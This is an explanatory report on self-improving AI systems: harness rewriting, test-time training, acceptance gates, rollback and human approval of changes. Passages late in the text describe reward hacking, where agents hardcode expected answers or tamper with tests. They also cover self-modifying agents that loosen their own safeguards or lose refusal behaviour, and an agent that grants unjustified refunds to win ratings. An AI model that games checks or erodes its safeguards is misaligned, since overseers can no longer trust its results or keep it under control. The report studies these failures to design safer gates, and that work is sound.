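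Clear feedback matters because it determines which lessons the system writes and helps select what to store. When Wei and colleagues stored failed attempts along with successful ones, Gemini's success rate on household tasks with ExpRAG fell from 59 percent in the main test to 25 percent. With ReMem, which prunes its memory, the rate fell only from 66 to 57 percent, so curation made up for much of the damage from bad examples. But repeated summarizing can remove useful details, as the collapse from 18,282 to 122 tokens shows. It seems safer to edit or remove individual entries and keep the original records.

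A support desk meets the first condition well because customers send similar messages every day. Its feedback is weaker because staff correct only the mistakes they notice. If the system counted every message that staff didn't move as a success, it would store many wrong labels as good examples and retrieve them when another customer sent the same complaint.

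## Revising the surrounding code and the model's weights

Prompts and notes change only what a model reads, and some failures have other causes. Suppose the support desk adds an agent that looks up customers' accounts and issues refunds, and its search tool shows only the first 20 matches for a name. To let the agent see the 35th John Smith, someone has to change a few lines of the tool's code. Other failures persist even with good tools because the model can't do the task well enough. The company then has to change the model's weights or switch to a stronger model.

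### What changes to the harness can repair

*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' failures by which ability fell short and matches each kind of failure with changes to the harness. The table applies this scheme to the support agent.

| Ability | Example of a failure | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools | The agent picks the wrong one of 40 tools | Hide irrelevant tools, or combine a common sequence into one tool |
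| Following instructions | It sends a customer the same apology three times | Add code that blocks a repeated message |
| Knowledge | It sends outage refunds to billing because its prompt lacks the new rule | Add the rule to the prompt |
| Handling long contexts | It loses track of the account number after reading 30 old emails | Have the email tool return short summaries |
| Planning | It issues a refund before checking the invoice | Supply a fixed plan, or build the order of steps into a tool |

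These changes can cause new failures. Every added tool makes it harder to choose among tools, and every added rule makes the prompt longer.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known program that rewrites its own harness takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are out of reach for practical software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their program keeps an archive of coding agents, starting with one, and repeats four steps:

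1. Pick a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test runs, propose one new feature and add it to its own code.
3. Test the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. It solved 20 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent. Its new abilities included editing part of a file without replacing the rest and having a model choose the best of several attempts at a task. When the original agent made all the edits, progress soon slowed, so the agents' improvements to themselves seem to have helped them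 make further ones.

The search used scores from the benchmarks' own tests to choose the winner. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full set. Nearly a third of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the search tasks. The SWE-bench scores also come from tasks used in the search, so they may be somewhat inflated.

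Zhang and colleagues also tested the agents under conditions that the search had not covered. The agent developed on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2 to 28.9 percent, while the one developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 percent. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 percent and the original agent 19 percent. A better editing tool probably helps most models, whereas a tuned prompt may depend on how one particular model behaves.

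The program never changed the model's weights or its own rule for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two related systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that makes the changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another system, Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task.

### Turning failures into patches

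*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts more effort into finding the cause of a failure before editing anything. It runs an agent on a small batch of training tasks. A second agent then searches the records of those runs and the harness code for the root cause, and writes a patch. If the patch improves the score on the same batch, AutoSaddler tests it on a separate development set. It also records which tasks the patch fixed or broke, and builds the next version from whichever earlier changes worked.

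Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved with the original harness, with a prompt tuned by GEPA, and with AutoSaddler's harness. The tasks are errands on a simulated smartphone in GAIA2, changes to large software projects in SWE-Bench Pro, and command-line work in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Test | Original | GEPA | AutoSaddler |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 62.0 |
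| SWE-Bench Pro: Ansible (Python) | 40.6 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: Flipt (Go) | 31.0 | 32.2 | 36.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: Element-web (TypeScript) | 41.1 | 45.2 | 43.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 50.0 |

The benchmarks' graders supplied the scores. In GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, the test tasks differed in kind from the training tasks. The GAIA2 test used the simulated phones of people who did not appear in training. For SWE-Bench Pro, all the training tasks came from one Python project. AutoSaddler gained 17 points on another Python project but only about 5 and 2 on the two projects in other languages, although three projects are too few to show that the language was the reason. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the test tasks did not differ in kind from the training tasks, it gained 10 points, or four tasks out of 40.

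These are good results under a shift, but AutoSaddler finished changing the harness before the test tasks arrived. It prepared the harness for a shift, as TextReg does for a prompt, rather than repairing it afterwards.

AutoSaddler's repairs depended on the development-set check. On the largest group of GAIA2 test tasks, the original harness scored 51.5 percent and AutoSaddler's scored 60.7 percent, but AutoSaddler's score fell to 50.0 percent when Park and colleagues removed the check. When they also removed the comparison of runs before and after each patch, AutoSaddler added a tool for progress messages, then forced the agent to use it instead of the ordinary messaging tool. The share of development tasks that the original harness passed but the new one failed rose from 8 to 22 percent.

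Changes to code broke fewer successful tasks than changes to text. Patches to prompts, tool descriptions and reminders fixed 58 percent of the failed tasks in a batch and broke 17 percent of the successful ones. Patches to executable code fixed 55 percent and broke 8 percent. Part of the difference may come from timing, because AutoSaddler made most of its code changes first. Without that schedule and a list of patch types to choose from, over 90 percent of its patches changed text.

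On GAIA2, AutoSaddler wrote 39 patches at an average cost of $14.56, or about $570 in total. That excludes the cost of running the agent on its tasks roughly 1,000 times, with each run using about 550,000 input tokens.

### Making a smaller model sufficient

Yang and colleagues instead aimed to replace an expensive model with a cheap one on routine office tasks. Their optimizer uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to read an agent's failed runs and edit its harness. It chooses which version to edit next much as GEPA does. They tried it with three small open models on seven tasks, including checking attendance records and writing software tests.

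In one task, an agent has to collect equipment requests, apply a budget policy and reply to the managers. The small model Gemma 4 solved 75 percent of the cases with the standard harness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97.3 percent. The optimizer gave Gemma a step-by-step plan, removed the tools it didn't need and added code that blocks an exact repeat of a message. Gemma then solved 98.3 percent of the cases at 8 percent of Gemini's cost.

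Accuracy improved significantly in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and task. Gemma's average rose from 31.4 to 80.2 percent, compared with 89.7 percent for Gemini. The most common change, found in 86 percent of the successful harnesses, was adding text to the model's context. Much of the gain therefore still came from wording. New tools were added in 43 percent of the successful harnesses.

Yang and colleagues estimate that a company would recover the $20 cost of an optimization run after 13 uses of the cheaper agent. But they ran the optimizer three times for each combination and kept the best result, so the full cost was $60, which would take nearly 40 uses to recover.

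The scores came from reference answers and test programs, and the final test used new cases of the same tasks, so the distribution did not change. The method also depends on repetition. Average accuracy with an optimized harness on two tasks fell from 89.1 to 68.0 percent when their workflows were more varied. The optimized harnesses did not transfer cleanly between models, so Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the search after every change of model.

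The weakest model, Ministral 3 8B, scored zero on two of the tasks both before and after harness optimization. A harness can supply a plan or a better tool, but the model still has to carry out the remaining steps.

### Training on the majority vote

Changing the weights can improve the model's own ability, but training needs a score for each answer. Test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the inputs it receives during use, usually has no correct answers to score against. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead use test-time reinforcement learning, which samples 64 answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that GEPA was compared with, then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

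The model trains without seeing the correct answers, so it supplies its own score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition (AIME) and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent on the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond. In these tests, the model trained on the same questions that later measured its accuracy. Training on one benchmark also improved its results on the others, so the gains were not limited to the questions it had practiced.

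The method goes wrong when the majority is wrong. Suppose the sorter gives ten answers to "The app crashed and now I've been charged twice", and six of them are "technical", although the billing team handles double charges. GRPO compares each reward r with the average reward r̄ for that message and divides by the standard deviation s:

advantage = (r − r̄) / s

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows how this might continue over three rounds.

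| Round | "technical" (wrong) | "billing" (right) | Average reward | Advantage of "technical" | Advantage of "billing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.6 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 2 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.8 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | none | 1.0 | 0 | – |

The average reward rises to its maximum while accuracy on this message falls from 40 percent to zero. In round 3, all the rewards are equal, so the message no longer affects the weights and nothing pushes the model back toward "billing".

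Training can raise a model's average accuracy while making it consistently wrong on some inputs. Suppose a message sorter gives the right answer in 80 percent of its samples for 85 out of 100 messages, and in only 40 percent for the other 15. Its average accuracy is 74 percent. If training makes the sorter always give its majority answer, the average rises to 85 percent, but the sorter now always gets those 15 messages wrong.

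Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found this pattern by following individual mathematics problems through training. Across three small models, performance fell on 21.6 percent of the problems, and only 0.7 percent went from unsolved to solved. Most of the improvement came from problems the models could already solve some of the time. The losses varied widely by model. On MATH-500, Llama 3.2 3B got worse on 53.8 percent of the problems, compared with only 0.8 percent for Qwen3 4B. Llama's average still rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent, so many of its losses must have been partial.

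Lin and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Early in training, the majority answer to a problem often changes from one step to the next. When it stops changing, the model has settled on an answer, and the model rarely recovers if that answer is wrong. Their remedy reduces rewards while the majority answer is unstable, gives small rewards to common minority answers, and skips some updates on problems where a contested answer has become dominant. It raised Qwen2.5 7B's average from 42.3 to 45.5 percent.

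None of this would help with the new refund policy, because the sorter's samples would all agree on the old answer. The method suits a shift in the inputs better. If most samples label "u took my money twice" correctly, training on such messages could make the sorter more reliable.

Other work changes different parts of the method. *SelectTTRL* (2026) keeps the majority vote and changes only which questions the model trains on. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an outside tool that can override a wrong majority answer.

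### Models that write their own training data

Another approach is to train a model on new information instead of on its own votes. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAL, which has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it, and the program trains the model on the passage and the list. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the program rewards the lists that led to the best answers, so the model gets better at writing its own training data.

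With Qwen2.5 7B, training on the passage alone raised accuracy only from 32.7 to 33.5 percent. Adding the model's own statements raised it to 39.7 percent, and two rounds of the outer loop raised it to 47.0 percent, slightly above the 46.3 percent with statements written by GPT-4.1. Zweiger and colleagues did at least as well with a simpler change, asking for a "long list" of statements instead of a list, which gave 49.3 percent accuracy without any outer loop. Using the outer loop with that prompt added a few points, and the best combination reached 55.6 percent.

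In SEAL's first experiment, people supplied both the passages and the reference answers that determined the reward. The test passages were new but of the same kind as those in training. In a second experiment, SEAL chose how to train a small model on visual puzzles and succeeded in 72.5 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent before outer-loop training. That test had only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had selected because the model could solve them with suitable training.

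SEAL also forgets what it learned earlier. When Zweiger and colleagues trained the model on one passage after another, with no protection against forgetting, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that tests each of SEAL's updates for forgetting and rejects or scales down those that cause too much. SHIFT-JEV also gates its weight updates. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) continues the work on repeatedly moving knowledge from a model's context into its weights.

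For the refund policy, SEAL would need the memo, some questions about it and their correct answers. Testing a single update takes 30 to 45 seconds on powerful hardware, and each round of the outer loop takes about six hours. Adding the memo to the prompt takes a moment. Training makes more sense when a company has too many documents to fit in a prompt, or needs to teach the model a skill that written instructions don't convey.

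### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies already use models for much of the work of improving models. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leading" means the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

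At a higher level of the scale, a system identifies a problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without a person. This is very close to the repair loop for a prompt. Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude worked at this level. The percentages are rough because Anthropic based them on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk.

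Even a much higher figure would not show that a deployed system can repair itself after an unforeseen shift. Anthropic's researchers choose the problem, decide what counts as an improvement, and can test a new model at length before customers use it. A model that can lead a research project could surely rewrite the sorter's prompt or the agent's search tool, but nobody has told the support-desk system that the refund policy changed, and its old tests still count the old answers as correct.

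Anthropic also monitors its agents closely. In August, about 30,000 of them were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action before it takes effect and blocks about one decision in 47,000. It says a second system reviews the records later and passes about 50 cases a week to people. The Decoder reports that human review of code had become the company's bottleneck by June.

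## Approving a change without a human

A revision can fix the failures that led to it and still make the system worse overall. The support desk therefore needs an acceptance gate, a rule for deciding whether a new version of the sorter's prompt replaces the current one. If no person approves the change, that rule has to be based on test results.

### Testing and releasing a revision

A gate usually combines a held-out test on messages not used in the revision with a regression test on messages the current version sorts correctly. The gate in *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) runs each candidate on the failure it should fix and on stored earlier successes, and keeps the current version if no candidate passes. Many systems have no such gate. According to *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), memory methods such as Reflexion and A-Mem keep new lessons without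 testing whether they break anything.

A change can raise the average success rate and still break tasks that used to work. In *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (2026), learned skills raised an agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 74 to 84 percent. The agent completed 23 tasks it had previously failed, but failed 10 it had previously completed. A paired test compares the old and new versions on each task and counts these fixes and breaks. Suppose a new prompt fixes 12 of 200 test messages and breaks four. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, 12 or more of the 16 changes would be fixes only about 4 percent of the time, so the improvement is probably real. With six fixes and three breaks, a result at least that good would occur about 25 percent of the time, and a cautious gate would keep the old prompt. *SAGE* (2026) uses a paired test that also penalizes breaks more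 heavily than it rewards fixes. On one mathematics benchmark, this cut the regression rate from 36.5 percent to zero and raised the final score from 34 to 49.

A gate can approve changes that make a system worse if its tests are too small. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents that act in the physical world, describes a loop that accepted a revision only if it beat the current version on the same cases. Success on held-out cases rose from 51 to 67 percent over 30 rounds. With only five runs per round, the final version scored 47 percent, worse than the starting version. Each round also gives a bad revision another chance to pass by luck. The gate in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) limits false acceptances across all rounds together, and it reached higher final scores than two other statistical gates.

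After the tests, the new version goes through a staged release, handling a small share of the traffic first. Suppose the desk gets 2,000 messages a day and a bad prompt raises the error rate from 10 to 22 percent. A full release would cause 240 extra errors a day, while a release to 5 percent of the traffic would cause 12. If the errors are detected, the system rolls back to the previous version. A staged release limits the damage while the company collects evidence, but the company still needs labels or corrections from staff to detect the errors.

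### When the old tests no longer apply

These tests all use past messages, so a gate can approve a prompt that fails on new ones. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in programs that check permissions. The original program checks a user's permission before every protected action. A language model rewrites it to save time, so that it stores the result and checks again only when the user's access token changes. The new version passes every test. Then the service introduces delegated permissions, which someone else can revoke without changing the token, and the program keeps acting on permissions after they are revoked.

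The researchers ran 48 such histories, with GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the editor. When the system chose among its stored programs by their old scores, it kept an unsafe one in 22 histories, although each of those archives contained a correct program. When the stored programs were rescored with the new tests, the system chose a correct one in all 48. Separate tests with new combinations of events still exposed unsafe behavior in three of the 48 histories that continued with refreshed scores.

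Zhang and colleagues themselves supplied the new rules and tests. The support desk would first have to get them from the refund memo, because rescoring its stored prompts on messages with outdated labels would change nothing.

Rejecting a bad revision also does not stop a bad version that is already running. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while returning to the original made them all safe. The original happened to be correct in this experiment but might not be after a policy change, so Zhang and colleagues also tried validated rollback, which restores an old version only if it passes the current tests and otherwise pauses the program. If the sorter were paused, staff would sort the mail by hand.

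It also mattered which version the models edited. Starting from the same 42 failed programs, three weaker models left 14 unsafe after six rounds when they edited the failed version, but only one when they edited the original. Stronger editors left fewer failures either way. With validated rollback, the final programs were fully correct and still cost over 43 percent less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of testing.

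### Verifier strength and recoverability

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, propose a rule for which changes may go live without a person's approval. They work at Uniphore, whose platform revises its own deployed agents. The rule depends on how far the company can trust its verifier and how easily it can undo a mistake.

Verifier strength, σ, measures how well a verifier agrees with a trusted reference. For their main experiment, Wang and Qi used agents that handle airline bookings in the τ²-bench benchmark. The reference was a program that mostly checks whether the booking database ends up in the right state. An LLM judge then marked the same 80 runs.

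| | Reference: success | Reference: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 30 | 4 |
| Judge: failure | 8 | 38 |

The strength is the Matthews correlation, which multiplies the two kinds of agreement, subtracts the product of the two kinds of error, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

σ = (30 · 38 − 4 · 8) / √(34 · 46 · 38 · 42) ≈ 0.70

A perfect verifier scores 1. One that always gives the same verdict scores 0, even though a judge that rejected every run here would have been right 52.5 percent of the time. The judge's score of 0.70 is uncertain (95 percent interval 0.36 to 1.00) because its errors were concentrated in a few tasks. All four false approvals came from attempts at a single task.

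Recoverability has three parts. The first is whether the old version still exists. If it does, undoing a change means restoring that version. If not, as when a company fine-tunes a model without keeping a copy of the original, a person or a system has to create a repair, and the repair must pass the same verifier that approved the mistake. The second is how much of the old behavior returns after the undo. The third is the blast radius, which is the share of tasks whose outcome differed while the change was live.

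The rule lets a change go live unattended only if the old version is stored and the verifier's measured strength is above a minimum. If nobody has measured the strength, the platform rejects the change and records why. Neither condition can make up for the other, because even a good verifier's rare mistakes would be permanent without a way to undo them, and being able to undo changes easily doesn't help if the verifier can't tell good ones from bad. Wang and Qi let edits to prompts, tools and skills run unattended on their platform. They require human approval for weight updates, even though the platform stores the old weights, because those updates depend on an LLM judge that may fail without warning.

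### A gate that always gave the same score

Wang and Qi found such a failure on their own platform. Before a model is fine-tuned, an LLM judge scores how varied the training examples are. Its prompt includes an instruction to lower the score when examples from a few source tasks dominate the set. In the deployed setup, this instruction had no effect, and the judge returned 0.25 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the examples were. In 9 of 37 configurations, the score stayed the same at all four levels of imbalance, and no error appeared.

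All nine used the smallest of three judge models, Claude Haiku 4.5, but so did 33 of the 37 configurations. A better comparison gave all three models identical inputs, and the two larger models' scores did respond to imbalance. The gate judged training data, not prompt edits, so 9 in 37 is a poor estimate of how often a prompt gate would fail. The nine cases do show that a verifier can appear to work while providing no information.

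A developer can easily detect this by deleting the information that the judge is supposed to use and checking whether its scores change. At the support desk, the developer could remove the customers' messages from the judge's input. If the judge still approved the same labels, its approval would not be evidence that the labels were correct. Wang and Qi also repaired their gate by replacing the vague instruction with a numerical rule. They told the judge to score at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples, and it did so in all 30 matched runs, compared with none under the old wording.

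### What Wang and Qi could and could not confirm

The rule assumes that weaker verifiers approve worse changes. To test this, Wang and Qi randomly flipped a growing share of the reference's verdicts, then used the corrupted verdicts to choose among eight candidate prompts. When the verdicts were worthless, the chosen prompt's solve rate was on average 6.7 percentage points lower than that of the prompt a perfect verifier would have picked.

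This trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and a second set of tasks, from a shop, showed no trend. The candidates were too similar for a bad choice to matter much, and Wang and Qi estimate that they would have needed about 220 test tasks instead of 20. A better verifier very likely helps when the candidates differ widely, but the experiment gives no basis for choosing a minimum verifier strength. Wang and Qi leave that choice to each company.

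The results on undoing changes are clearer. Two batches of runs with the same unchanged agent agreed on the outcome of 95 percent of tasks. Restoring a stored prompt reproduced the original outcomes at the same rate, as expected when the text is identical. Wang and Qi then hid the old prompt and had a model write three replacements. These matched the original agent on 75, 83 and 90 percent of tasks, compared with 98 percent for a repeat of the original on the same tasks. The gate rejected all three, so the change would have stayed in place.

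Even a perfect restoration of the old prompt does not undo all the damage done while a changed prompt was live, such as a refund the agent has already paid. While each of three approved prompts was live, between 24 and 28 percent of tasks had a different outcome than with the original prompt, compared with 8 percent between runs of the original. The changes therefore altered about 17 percent of outcomes beyond the normal noise. Eighteen tasks went from failure to success and 20 went from success to failure, so the average success rate barely moved. A company that watched only the average would miss these changes in what individual customers received.

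### How many approved edits are bad

Suppose an optimizer proposes 100 edits to the sorter's prompt and 20 of them are good. If the judge wrongly accepts 10 percent of bad edits and wrongly rejects 21 percent of good ones, it accepts 8 bad edits and about 16 good ones. About a third of the accepted edits are bad, even though the judge classifies about 88 of the 100 correctly.

Wang and Qi measured the error rates in this example by testing their judge on single task runs, not on edits. A real gate would compare many runs for each edit, so random errors would partly cancel out, but errors that recur on the same task would not.

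The share of bad edits depends heavily on which error the verifier makes more often. Another of Wang and Qi's verifiers checked whether the agent's actions matched a reference list. Its strength was 0.67, almost the same as the judge's, but it wrongly approved 21 percent of failures and rejected 12 percent of successes. At those rates, nearly half of the accepted edits would be bad. Wang and Qi therefore suggest a separate limit on false approvals.

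The judge's approvals also become less reliable as good edits become rarer. If only five of the 100 proposals were good, the judge would accept about four of them and nine or ten bad ones, so about 70 percent of its approvals would be mistakes. A sorter that already works well probably has few good edits left, so changes to it need a stricter gate than changes to a poor one.

### Optimizing against the verifier

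That calculation assumes the proposals are independent of the judge, but an optimizer keeps proposing edits until one passes. If each version of a bad edit has an independent 10 percent chance of approval, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 65 percent. An optimizer that reads the judge's comments can improve on those odds, because the comments show what the judge rewards. Its search then also favors edits that the judge rewards by mistake.

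OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, a guide written with the consulting firm Bain, unintentionally shows how automated graders can approve a bad prompt. The guide's agent summarizes technical documents about a drug. Four graders check whether a summary contains the exact chemical names, is about 100 words long, resembles the source text, and, according to an LLM judge, keeps the important facts. A prompt passes if its summary passes three of the four checks. A copy of the source would pass every check except the one for length. In the sample run, the final prompt forbade the summarizer to "paraphrase, summarize, interpret". It passed on the last two document sections with total scores of 2.95 and 3.00 out of 4, about what a long copy would get. The graders were probably not the only cause, since the human-written instructions for the optimizer already prohibited paraphrasing and omission.

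An agent can also cheat deliberately, which researchers call reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write the expected answers directly into their code or tamper with the tests. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker in December that measures how often models do this. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 percent. The rates also depend on the tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found rates between zero and 13.9 percent across 13 models.

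The gap between models suggests that a company can avoid much of the problem by choosing its model carefully, but even a low rate of cheating is too high for a loop that runs all day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet such chances many times a day. At a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent with 100 independent chances to cheat would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once.

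A second verifier can catch crude cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that an LLM judge was very good at spotting unambiguous cheating on programming tasks, and that held-out tests added little. Subtler cases are harder to count. The UK government's AI Security Institute treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds because its monitor can miss some instances. It also helps to deny the program that writes revisions permission to weaken its own acceptance test, as in *RegenHarness* (2026), a design for robot agents.

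### Safety that the score does not measure

A revision can pass a fair test and still remove something important that the test did not cover. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent before and after it built up a memory of strategies for repairing software. The agent's refusal rate for harmful programming requests fell from 99.4 percent to 54.4 percent with the memory in its prompt, even though nobody had attacked it or given it harmful examples.

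In another of their experiments, which resembles the support desk, a simulated service agent learned from customers' ratings over 100 conversations. It behaved safely until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. A gate that used those ratings would have approved the change.

Every remedy that Shao and colleagues tested helped, but none was enough. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories only as references raised its refusal rate to 66.9 percent. In another system, automatic optimization of the workflow had lowered the refusal rate from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, mainly by adding a step that picked the most detailed of several drafts. Adding a safety instruction to that step raised the rate only to 13.1 percent. For a model that had trained on its own data, extra safety training raised the share of safe replies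 from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) found that safeguards can also disappear without visible harm. The agent's prompt contained four rules against using another person's login, and either of two of them was enough to prevent it. Deleting one of those two therefore had almost no effect that a test could detect. Five of six agents ended up without adequate protection when the gate accepted any version that solved more tasks, but none did when it used a paired significance test.

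The paired test failed when the safeguards made the agent less successful at its tasks. Removing such a safeguard raises the score, and a larger test makes the gain easier to confirm. In a second environment, all six agents stayed protected when the tests used 20 tasks, but none did when they used 40 tasks with the same safeguards. The larger tests made the result less safe because they hardly measured safety.

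The loss of safeguards may become visible only when the model changes. After several safeguards were deleted, one agent misused logins in 2.5 percent of runs with its usual model, but in 57.5 percent with a weaker model. In most of these experiments, the researchers proposed the deletions themselves. When a model could rewrite the text freely, it rarely deleted a whole rule but often loosened one. Two remedies worked, according to So and colleagues. The system can forbid edits to the safety rules, or it can test each new version with one safeguard removed at a time to see whether the others still hold.

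### What companies do now

In June, *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026) introduced Google's tool for improving agents, which leaves approval to the developer. A coding agent chooses the tests, runs them, reads the failures and proposes a fix. A separate service scores the result, so the program that wrote the fix never grades it. Melnyk and Dai advise developers to treat the scores as a signal and to trust differences between versions more than any single score.

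The choice of test can determine whether a fault is caught. When users of a trip-planning agent changed their plans midway, the agent sometimes ignored the change. In one such conversation, Google's general-purpose judge still gave the agent a score of 0.80, because it met four of the judge's five criteria. A custom test for this fault found it in 21 percent of cases before a fix and 5 percent after.

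OpenAI's guide automates more. Once a new prompt scores above the threshold, it replaces the old one, and the program keeps every version to allow rollback. The guide is a teaching example, and it recommends that people approve new prompts in production. The approval check in its code also has gaps. If all three attempts on a document section fail, the loop moves on with a newly written prompt that no grader has scored. In the part that uses GEPA, the validation examples are also in the training set, so validation cannot detect overfitting to those examples.

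LinkedIn's support system comes closer to running unattended. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that usually runs weekly and also starts when the help articles change or a monitor detects a regression. New prompts go live only after regression tests and a staged release, and the system can return to the previous version. People write the business rules, and the optimizer discards any prompt that breaks them. People also occasionally label conversations to keep the automatic graders accurate.

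In a two-week test on live traffic, the system routed requests correctly 30.6 percentage points more often than the earlier agent with its handwritten prompt. The share of questions that customers resolved without staff rose by 9 points. This is the best evidence here from a real support desk, but the new system also changed how the agent searches for information, so the gains can't be attributed to the prompt optimizer alone. The test also didn't include a version without the gate, so it doesn't show how many bad changes the gate stopped.

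### How much approval to keep

One reason to approve changes without a human is speed. According to Wang and colleagues, one round of manual prompt revision at LinkedIn could take weeks, and customers face the old faults in the meantime. Prompts are also easy to store and restore, so a bad edit can be undone. A person who approves dozens of edits a week may stop reading them carefully, and can easily overlook a missing safeguard in a long prompt if no test detects it. Nobody seems to have measured how often human approvers catch bad edits that a good gate has let through.

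In the earlier example, the judge accepted about 16 good edits and 8 bad ones. Suppose a good edit helps as much per day as a bad one harms, and a human reviewer takes a day to decide on each edit and catches every bad one. Human approval then loses about 16 days of improvement, one for each good edit, and keeps 8 bad edits from going live. It does more good than harm if a bad edit would otherwise stay live for more than about two days. The company might do better without approval if it labels samples daily and can roll back quickly, but without labels a bad edit could stay live for months.

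This comparison leaves out the strongest reasons for having a person approve changes. Some harms are far larger than the benefit of a typical good edit, and a rollback can't undo them. *Self-Harness* (2026), which accepts edits automatically if they do not lower the pass rate, concedes that riskier changes need a stronger gate. A person may also know something that no test covers, such as the new refund policy.

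The company could therefore require human approval for only some edits, depending on what they change. A gate could approve new wording for the existing categories, as long as it has recent labels and the old prompt is stored. An edit that changes which team handles a request, loosens a safety rule or lets an agent pay out money would go to a person. A program would have to tell the two kinds of edit apart, which is difficult because a change of wording can alter the policy without appearing to. Rules that the optimizer cannot edit, like LinkedIn's, reduce that risk, but someone still has to update them when the policy changes.
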